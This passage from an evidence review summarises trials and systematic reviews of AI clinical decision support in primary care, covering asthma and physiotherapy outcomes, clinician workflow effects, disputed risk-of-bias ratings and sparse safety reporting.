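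Only two of the ten studies measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In a trial of 184 children with asthma, 12% of those whose clinicians had AI support had a flare-up, compared with 15% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval of 0.37 to 1.96, so the trial could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. Clinicians estimated, without being timed, that the support cut their review of a child's records from 11.3 minutes to 3.5.

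The second trial involved 724 adults with muscle or joint pain. The AI system found similar past patients and suggested treatments to the physiotherapist. Patients treated with AI support and those who had usual care reported about the same overall improvement, but 59.7% of the AI group had a clinically important improvement in function, compared with 70.3% of the usual-care group. The physiotherapists used the system little, and mainly to reinforce what they already did, so its advice may not explain the worse result. The difference was also smaller than the 15 percentage points the researchers had set in advance as clinically important.

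Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, reviewed 11 studies, some of them the same. They found the most consistent benefits in how clinicians worked, particularly in structured tasks such as screening and referral. Effects on patients were limited and inconsistent. They also cite earlier research in which decision support without AI slightly to moderately improved prescribing, test ordering and record-keeping but did not consistently improve outcomes. The gap between improving clinicians' work and improving patients' outcomes is therefore older than language models, and a more capable model will not necessarily close it.

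The two teams of reviewers disagreed about the quality of the electrocardiogram, asthma and physiotherapy trials, although both used the same standard tool for judging risk of bias. Jain and colleagues had "some concerns" about all three, while Naye and colleagues rated the risk as high in each. Both teams found little evidence about safety in the studies. Only two of the 11 studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed had specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI's advice.
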